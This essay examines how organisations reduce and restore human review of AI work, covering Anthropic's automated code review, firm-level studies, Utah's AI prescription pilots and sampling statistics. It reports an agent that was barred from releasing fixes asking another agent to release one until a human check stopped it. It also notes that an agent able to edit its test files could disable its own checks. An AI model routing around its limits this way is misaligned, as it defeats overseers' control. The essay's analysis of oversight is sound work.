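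Next, a classifier assesses the risk of the change and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. The folder feature might not need anyone's approval. Changes to some parts of the code always need human approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's response to the post, lists billing, the program that installs updates, and the files that control the automatic tests. Protecting the test files is sensible because an agent that could edit them unsupervised could switch off the checks on its own work.

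After the merge, Anthropic's employees use the feature first. The team then releases it gradually and can switch it off if something goes wrong.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes the company-wide rules in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Anthropic sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code". Some entire codebases have strict human approval rules. Elsewhere, the system logs every automated approval with the signals and reasoning behind it, and people review a sample weighted towards riskier changes.

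Dividing the bad approvals found by the changes checked can overstate the overall error rate in a sample like this, because staff check a larger share of the riskier changes. Suppose Claude approves 1,000 medium-risk and 9,000 low-risk changes in a month. Staff check 200 of the medium-risk changes and find ten that Claude should have rejected, or 5%. They check 180 of the low-risk changes and find one, or about 0.6%. There were therefore probably about 50 bad approvals in each group, or 1% of all 10,000, although a single low-risk case makes this a rough estimate. Dividing the 11 bad approvals by the 380 changes checked would give 2.9%. Clinton doesn't say how large Anthropic's sample is or how many bad approvals people find in it, though those numbers would be more informative than most of the results the company reports.

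Anthropic also tests its automated reviewers. When it introduces a new one, a person has to approve the reviewer's comments until Anthropic trusts it, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past it, which is a version of seeding errors with an AI as the reviewer.

Clinton also describes a human check that worked. Anthropic has an agent that investigates faults and can suggest a repair but isn't allowed to release one. After a model upgrade, this agent asked another Claude agent on Slack to release the repair, and a human review step stopped the attempt. Clinton concluded that the company should limit what agents can access and do, including through other agents, rather than rely on its instructions to them.

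In March 2026, Anthropic said its Code Review product wouldn't approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". By October, the classifier on the Claude Code team could let a change through without a person's approval. Customers can now make a similar choice with Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, by writing a policy that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of their code and where Claude may approve them.

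### What Anthropic's results can show

Anthropic reports that 54% of its pull requests now receive substantive review comments, up from 16% before it introduced Code Review. This probably reflects a real improvement, because people had been skimming many changes. But a comment doesn't always identify a bug, and the share can also rise because engineers submit larger or worse changes, even if the reviewers are no better. Anthropic reports that Code Review's agents found something in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50.

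Engineers mark fewer than 1% of the agents' findings as incorrect, but the true error rate may be higher because engineers may not mark a mistaken finding if they ignore it or let an agent "fix" the supposed problem.

According to Clinton, today's automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The checks in place at the time missed all of those bugs, so catching a third would be a useful gain. But the estimate may be too optimistic for new bugs. paddo notes that the Claude Code team turns every past incident into a test for its AI reviewer and keeps a change to the reviewer only if the reviewer's score rises. If engineers improved the reviewer using the same incidents that Clinton counted, it would do better on those than on unfamiliar ones. Testing it on incidents that were never used to improve it would be fairer.

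The Claude Code team also reports that merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but the number of reverts may not have fallen. For example, a team that went from reverting 2% of 1,000 merged changes a month to reverting 1.2% of 2,000 would go from 20 reverts to 24. The revert rate also leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed and bugs that the team handles by switching off a feature or writing a new fix.

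None of these results shows what would have happened if people had kept reading more of the code. The models may have improved over the same months, which could have reduced reverts under either process. Anthropic could separate the effect of the review process from that of better models by randomly sending some of the changes that qualify for automatic approval to a person, then comparing how often each group causes an incident.

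Other companies report similar results. Clinton says the software company Intercom automatically approves 19% of its pull requests, and that its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. Downtime is a better measure than comments because it affects customers directly, but Intercom's figures also lack a comparison group. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in such results because it sells automated review. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Ship, another set of review agents, in beta in November 2026.

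### What happened at several hundred firms

The economists Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied what happens to software firms after they adopt AI coding tools. Their data come from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' work. Jellyfish checked the paper for confidential information but not for its scientific content. The November 2026 version covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers from January 2021 to August 2026.

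Firms adopted the tools at different times, which gave Chen and Stratton a comparison group. Suppose one firm adopts coding agents in January and its monthly pull requests rise from 100 to 140, while those of a firm without agents rise from 100 to 110 over the same months. The first firm would probably have gained ten anyway, so the agents' estimated effect is 30 extra pull requests a month. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

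The method assumes that the two firms would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because when a firm buys agents often depends on how long its lawyers and security staff take to approve the purchase. The assumption would be wrong if firms tended to buy agents just as they began an ambitious new project.

The table compares the paper's August version, which used data up to March, with the November results. The November results come from Woodruff's (2026) summary in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

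| After a firm adopts coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Finished tasks | No clear change | +14%, of borderline significance |
| Time from submission to approval | Longer | +56% |
| Comments per change | More | +39% |

In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12% in finished tasks, so the new estimate is a noticeable revision. Better agents might explain the change, since the later data include five more months, but the set of firms also changed. In both versions, finished work grew much less than the amount of code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports the same pattern in different data. It also reports that the number of new apps on four large marketplaces rose moderately, but total use didn't.

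Longer approval times don't necessarily mean that the code is worse. If changes arrive at random and vary in how long they take to review, the simplest model of a queue gives:

average days to approval = 1 / (changes reviewers can handle per day − changes arriving per day)

A team that can handle 50 changes a day and receives 45 approves each one an average of a fifth of a day after it arrives. If the team receives 49, the average is a full day. A 9% increase in changes therefore makes approval take five times as long, even though each change is as good as before.

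A queue can't explain all of the delay, because reviewers also spent about 59% longer on a change once they had started. The changes may have been larger, or reviewers may have been more careful with code that no colleague had written. But Chen and Stratton also found in August that a larger share of changes needed revision, and their model implies that the submitted code got worse.

Even so, the number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Reviewers may have compensated for the worse submissions. Suppose 10% of changes used to contain a bug and reviewers caught 60% of those, leaving bugs in 4% of changes. If agents raise the share of changes with a bug to 15% and more careful reviewers catch 73% of those, about 4% will still have one. Users then wouldn't notice that the drafts had got worse, because reviewers had spent more time checking them.

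Woodruff, a software developer, had written days earlier that most teams respond to the increase in AI code by approving it without checking it properly. He withdrew the claim after reading the study, because the typical firm seemed to put more effort into review. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms moved staff time from coding, which fell by 23%, to review, which rose by 43%. Woodruff attributes the gap between pull requests and finished work to reviewers sending bad changes back. This probably explains part of the gap, but some of the extra changes may have been waiting in the queue, and developers may have split one task into several pull requests.

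He reasonably cautions that firms that pay to analyse their engineering may be unusually disciplined, and that bug reports can miss serious outages, for which the study has no data.

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* reports less reassuring figures from the analytics vendor Faros AI, which compared 22,000 developers' work in the periods when their organisations used AI least and most. In the high-use periods, the median time in review was more than five times as long, and 31% more pull requests were merged without any review. Overloaded teams could well take longer to review some changes and skip review for others. But Faros had no comparison group like Chen and Stratton's, so it can't separate the effect of AI from other changes between the periods.

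Such studies may become harder to do because some developers now review changes inside a conversation with an agent and never open a pull request, which leaves no public record for researchers to count.

### Agents that review their own code

In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe by the engineering publication LeadDev, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). But 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so in many organisations both agents and people review the code.

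Human reviewers may not be learning much from the AI-written code they read. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. 30% said their organisations track how much AI processing they use, but only 22% said they track the defects that reach customers. An organisation can't know whether either kind of review works unless it tracks those defects.

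CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review. It benefits if readers conclude that human reviewers are overwhelmed and that the agent that wrote the code shouldn't check it. The answers may still be accurate, but they are opinions from people who chose to respond, so the exact percentages are less reliable than Chen and Stratton's measurements.

An agent's work may not get an independent check if the agents reviewing it run on the same model. Clinton says that giving each of Anthropic's review agents a narrow task prevents them from sharing biases and blind spots. An agent looking only for security problems will notice things a general reviewer skips. But paddo points out that all the reviewers described in the October post are Claude, so they could all miss the same bug and vote that nothing was wrong.

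paddo looked at 51 cases in which a model from another company reviewed a code change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude accepted as real on re-examination, and in 29 it found a serious one. One bug would have let a user read another user's files. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong, so a person or program has to check them.

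These numbers probably exaggerate the benefit of switching models. Twelve of the 29 serious cases came from a single pull request, and programmers had changed some of the code between the two reviews. Nobody compared the results with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. Paddo's coding tests provide better evidence of shared blind spots. One Claude model failed the same two checks in all four attempts at a task, while a Google model passed them every time. Those tests covered writing code rather than reviewing it, but a model that repeatedly makes a mistake may well overlook it in a review. A review by a different model is cheap enough to be worth trying, provided the company measures what the review finds.

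More rounds of review can also be wasteful. One of Anthropic's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds overnight. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) notes that the reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. The team's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink.

### Must anyone understand the whole program?

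Code review finds bugs, but it also helps a team understand its own program, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. When a person reads a colleague's change, they learn where things are and why the colleague built them that way. The software company Swarmia calls this building a mental model of how the system works.

Anthropic wrote in its post on code review that nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code and that nobody needs to. *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head* (claudenews, 2026) restates the reasoning that Claude can explain any part of the code when someone needs to know. Few people could ever explain every part of a large program, so this is less radical than it sounds. Even someone making an emergency repair to the billing system only needs to understand billing.

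The anonymous blogger behind claudenews objects that Claude both writes the code and explains it. If Claude is wrong about what its code does, its explanation may repeat the mistake, and an engineer who has never read that part of the program is unlikely to notice. Engineers can check some explanations by running the program. But if Claude says that a customer's data is safe because only one function can access it, the engineer has to know whether any other function can access it.

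Woodruff's objection is about the supply of qualified reviewers. In Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code did 83% of the reviews. A company can buy more AI agents in an afternoon, but a new engineer needs months to learn a complicated system. If reviewers stop reading code because agents read it for them, fewer people will be able to review a risky change. An engineer at Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, suggests that teams use the time they save on writing code to keep up with changes in their systems and discuss how those systems should develop.

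In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) says he no longer reads code and tells other developers to stop too, unless they work on systems where a failure could threaten lives. Instead, agents produce evidence that the code works, another model checks the evidence, and he asks about exceptions and matters that need his judgement.

For a prototype that nobody depends on, Bronsdon is probably right. For code that handles money, private data or safety, a company needs at least one person who knows each important part well enough to recognise a bad explanation, though nobody has to understand the whole program. Anthropic's rule that some code always needs a person's approval seems meant to meet this need. But the rule works only if approvers keep reading the code. If they approve unfamiliar changes on Claude's advice, they will gradually lose the knowledge they need to recognise a bad explanation.

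Companies also disagree about whether the amount of review should depend on the author. At Anthropic, the number of people who must approve a change depends on the change, not on who wrote it. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review, but that it tracks the defects each engineer introduces. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, a person reviews their changes until their record improves. This makes sense, because the same small change is riskier from someone who keeps misjudging what is safe.

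### Decisions the AI labs have kept with people

Letting an agent approve a small code change is very different from letting it decide what a laboratory should study. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) reports that METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

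Clinton writes that engineers at Anthropic direct the work, set its intent and are responsible for final approval, although under the sampling arrangement a person doesn't look at every change before release. People still decide whether to trust a new automated reviewer, and they approve changes to the most sensitive code.

METR found that people made these decisions, but AI may still have influenced them. If a research director chose between three projects after reading an agent's summary of each, the choice would still count as the director's. In Anthropic's coin-flip trial, the analysts also made the final choices, but the agent's preference largely determined them.

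The finding is also old for a fast-moving subject. METR's assessment period ended on 16 March 2026, before the twelvefold rise in daily code changes at Anthropic. In October, Kanke still wrote that labs hadn't delegated the choice of research directions, but cited METR's report and nothing newer.

Kanke tested whether agents are good at a small part of that job, choosing which experiments to run. Six models, alone or in teams, read seven recent papers on language technology and proposed 415 inexpensive follow-up experiments. They ranked their proposals before another agent carried them out. Three AI auditors judged whether each experiment was sound and valuable, and two AI judges had already searched the literature to see whether it was new. By these judgements, 194 of the experiments were sound, valuable and new.

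It was less clear that the agents could choose well among their own ideas. Their top choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the first experiment the agent had written down. The study covered only small experiments in one field, and no human researchers ranked the proposals for comparison, so it can't show whether a lab's own scientists would have chosen better.

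## When to reduce review and when to restore it

An organisation can stop reading most of an AI's outputs once it has good evidence that few are wrong. It needs to collect that evidence while people still check everything, because later most errors will go unnoticed. It should therefore reduce review in steps, for one class of output at a time, and keep the ability to restore it.

### From full review to a sample

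The AI should first run alongside the existing process. At the invented benefits agency, caseworkers would keep writing letters while the AI drafts the same ones. Caseworkers wouldn't see the AI's drafts, so the drafts couldn't anchor their judgment, and claimants would receive only the caseworkers' letters. A supervisor would compare the two versions and, where they differ, find out which is right. The supervisor should also recheck some letters where the versions agree, since both may contain the same mistake.

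Next, the agency starts sending AI-drafted letters, and a caseworker reviews every one. The agency plants errors to measure what share reviewers catch, and it keeps separate figures for each type of letter because a good overall average can hide poor results for one type.

Low-risk types with a good record can then move to sampling review. Most of these letters go out unread, and auditors check a random share. Letters that stop a payment stay with a caseworker, however good the AI's record is. (Anthropic samples its automated code approvals in a similar way, with more checks on riskier changes.)

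The auditors have to check each sampled letter more thoroughly than the caseworkers did. Because the sample is small, they can spend half an hour on each letter, enough time to phone the claimant or compare the stated wage with the employer's records.

### What a run of clean checks proves

Suppose auditors thoroughly check n random letters and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

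(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean letters, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. If 1% of letters were wrong, auditors would find 300 clean ones only about 5% of the time, so the agency can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. One error in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and the agency would then need about 475 letters in total, with no second error, to support the same claim.

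The rule assumes that the auditors find every error. If they catch only a share d, the limit becomes:

p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

If reviewers catch 60% of errors, they must check 500 letters and find no errors to support a claim that the error rate is below 1%. For omissions, which the caseworkers in the earlier example caught only 15% of the time, they must check 2,000. The agency may therefore learn more from spending half an hour on each of 300 letters than from looking quickly at 1,000.

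The agency must also decide in advance how many letters to check, and accept the result. If 1% of letters were wrong and it checked a new batch of 300 every month until one had no errors, it would have about a 45% chance of finding such a batch within a year.

This method cannot rule out rare catastrophes. To show that fewer than one discharge instruction in 100,000 contains a fatal dose, a hospital would need 300,000 clean checks. At 500 checks a month, that would take 50 years, and the hospital would replace the AI many times before then. A clean sample is therefore no reason to remove the pharmacist or the program that blocks unsafe doses.

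### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask an AI service called Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs that treat conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the price as $4.

The state and the company signed the terms in October 2025, although the published document is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Physicians would review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy received them, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They would then review 5% to 10% each month.

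A total of 250 patients across 190 drugs averages fewer than two per drug, so the AI could have advanced with almost no evidence about most of them. The state later fixed this. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 filled prescriptions, and the office must approve the move to the second phase. The office also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list.

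The Doctronic agreement lists the relevant measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing thresholds. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has published numerical thresholds for a second Utah pilot, in which the company Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions.

| Stage | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Physician reviews before the pharmacy gets the renewal | First 250 in each medication group | First 250; over 98% agreement to advance |
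| Physician reviews every renewal afterwards | Next 1,000 | Next 1,000; over 99% agreement to advance |
| Physician reviews a sample | 5% to 10% a month | Random sample each month |

Legion can pass the first stage with up to four disagreements in 250. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, the true disagreement rate could then be as high as about 3.6%. That seems acceptable because physicians still review every renewal in the next stage, but they review each one after the pharmacy has received it, which may be too late for some patients.

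Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the rest, and at least one of the two physicians approved in 97% of cases.

The 97% figure is generous because the second physician saw only the objections. Rechecking the approvals might have turned up more objections. Both physicians also relied on information the AI had gathered. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, note that nothing public shows the system can see a patient's laboratory results. If a patient doesn't mention that her last blood test was alarming, the AI and both physicians could agree on a dangerous renewal.

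But the two physicians disagreed with each other about at least 6% of the recommendations (97% minus 91%), so a human physician might fail Legion's 98% test too. A fairer benchmark is how often physicians disagree among themselves. Utah now expects companies in its programme to publish that baseline and the results that triggered each change of phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*.

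Later figures show that the evidence builds up slowly. Of 2,317 requests from January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600. If only those prescriptions count, at most two medication groups can have reached 250. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI about safety. Doctronic reports no adverse events, and ten volunteer clinicians are now checking its figures for the state.

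After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, so the staged design had at least kept the AI from advancing on schedule. The agreement is weaker on restoring review. The state can cancel the pilot at any time or demand new safeguards, but no clause describes what would return a single medication group to full review.

### When to bring full review back

An organisation should write down its triggers for restoring review before it reduces anything. These would suit the benefits agency:

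| Trigger | What the agency should do |
|---|---|
| A new model version, or changed instructions to the model | Review every letter until the new version passes the original test |
| A new kind of case, such as a new benefit or a change in the law | Review every letter of that kind |
| More complaints, or more reversals on appeal | Review every letter of the affected type and look for the cause |
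| A lower catch rate | Give reviewers more time, and have auditors recheck recent approvals |
| Fewer edits with no known cause | Plant errors to find out whether the drafts improved or the reviewers stopped looking |

The first trigger is easy to overlook because a software update may look minor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes a commentary in which Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", where a vendor changes a tool after adoption and the change gets less scrutiny than the original tool did. Doctronic's physicians judged 31% of the AI's refusals to renew prescriptions to be overcautious, and a Doctronic founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That could help patients, but the tuned system would approve cases that the old one sent to a physician, so the old agreement rate would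 no longer apply. The state's office has said it isn't rushing to reduce overcaution.

A rise in reversals on appeal is good evidence of a problem, but a low number is weak evidence that there isn't one, because people who were overpaid rarely appeal.

### One reduction and one restoration

Suppose 4,000 of the agency's 10,000 monthly letters go to claimants whose circumstances haven't changed. The agency decides in advance to review only a sample of these letters if the upper limit on their error rate is below 2%, roughly the point at which reading every letter stops being worthwhile.

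During three months of full review, caseworkers correct real errors in 36 of 12,000 such letters, or 0.3%. They catch 60 of 100 planted errors, so the estimated error rate is 0.3% / 60% = 0.5%. Auditors also thoroughly check 600 of the original drafts, because the reviewed letters would lack the errors caseworkers fixed and include any they introduced. They find two errors, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1%. Appeals reverse about two of these letters a month, no more than before the agency used AI.

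The planted errors may not resemble the real ones, the audit is small, and some wronged claimants never appeal. But these weaknesses are different, so it is reassuring that all the figures support the same conclusion. Full review was also doing little good, since each month caseworkers fixed about 12 of these letters and spoiled about 20, at a cost of $6,000. The agency replaces it with a thorough check of 200 letters a month, which takes 100 hours and costs $1,800.

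It will also restore full review if a month's sample contains four or more errors. If the error rate stays at 0.5%, chance alone will trigger this in about 2% of months. If the rate rises to 4%, full review will be triggered about 96% of the time. A rise to 2% would trigger it only a little more than half the time, which is one reason to watch appeals as well.

Six months later, the figures have changed:

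| | When sampling began | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in audited letters of the sampled type | 2 in 600 | 8 in 400 over two months |
| Letters of that type reversed on appeal, per month | 2 | 9 |
| Real errors corrected in the other 6,000 letters | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| Planted errors caught in the other letters | 60% | 30% |
| Estimated error rate in the other letters | 6.3% | 9% |

The audit found three errors in the first of the two months, one short of the trigger, and five in the second. In the other letters, dividing corrections by the catch rate suggests that the drafts were getting worse, although a manager who looked only at the corrections would have thought they were improving. That estimate is uncertain because the agency planted only 50 errors that month, and the true error rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 14%. Together with the audit and the appeals, it is still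 enough to act on.

The agency then learns that its vendor replaced the model two months ago without telling it. If the contract had required notice, the first trigger would have restored full review on the day of the change.

Sending the 4,000 letters back to the caseworkers would achieve little. If 2% are now wrong, caseworkers who catch 30% of errors would fix 24 letters a month and spoil about 20. The agency should return to the old model if the vendor still offers it, or have caseworkers write these letters until reviewers have enough time to catch errors again. It should also recheck the 8,000 letters it sent under the new model, of which about 160 are probably wrong.

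### Will cost pressure make the reduction permanent?

A sceptic could reply that no agency will behave like this. Reading those 4,000 letters used to take 333 hours a month, the work of two people. Once the agency has cut their jobs, it can't restore full review in a week, because new caseworkers need months to learn the rules. Managers will also be tempted to dismiss a sample with five errors as bad luck.

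Thresholds fixed in advance make that harder. If the agency has published a limit of four errors in 200, a manager has to explain openly why five don't count. Utah's office says in its answers to the public that missing a benchmark "stops the advance". It also limits each agreement to 12 months unless it grants an extension. The benefits agency could similarly let its permission to sample lapse every year unless someone presents fresh evidence. Busy managers are most likely to do nothing, and in that case full review would return.

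Whoever sets a threshold can usually change it. Utah made Doctronic's criteria stricter during the pilot, but it could have loosened them, and the office that decides has a duty to foster innovation as well as to protect the public. In April, the state's medical licensing board, which has only an advisory role, asked for the pilot to be suspended. Officials refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer for the first phase, but it won't be true in the third.

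The benefits agency should therefore give the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the review budget, such as its head of audit. It should also keep the two caseworkers, perhaps to hear claimants before a payment stops, and have them write some routine letters every month so that they can return to reviewing at short notice. The agency should include their pay when it first estimates how much sampling would save. An estimate that assumes they will be dismissed overstates the saving, because the agency would need them to restore full review.
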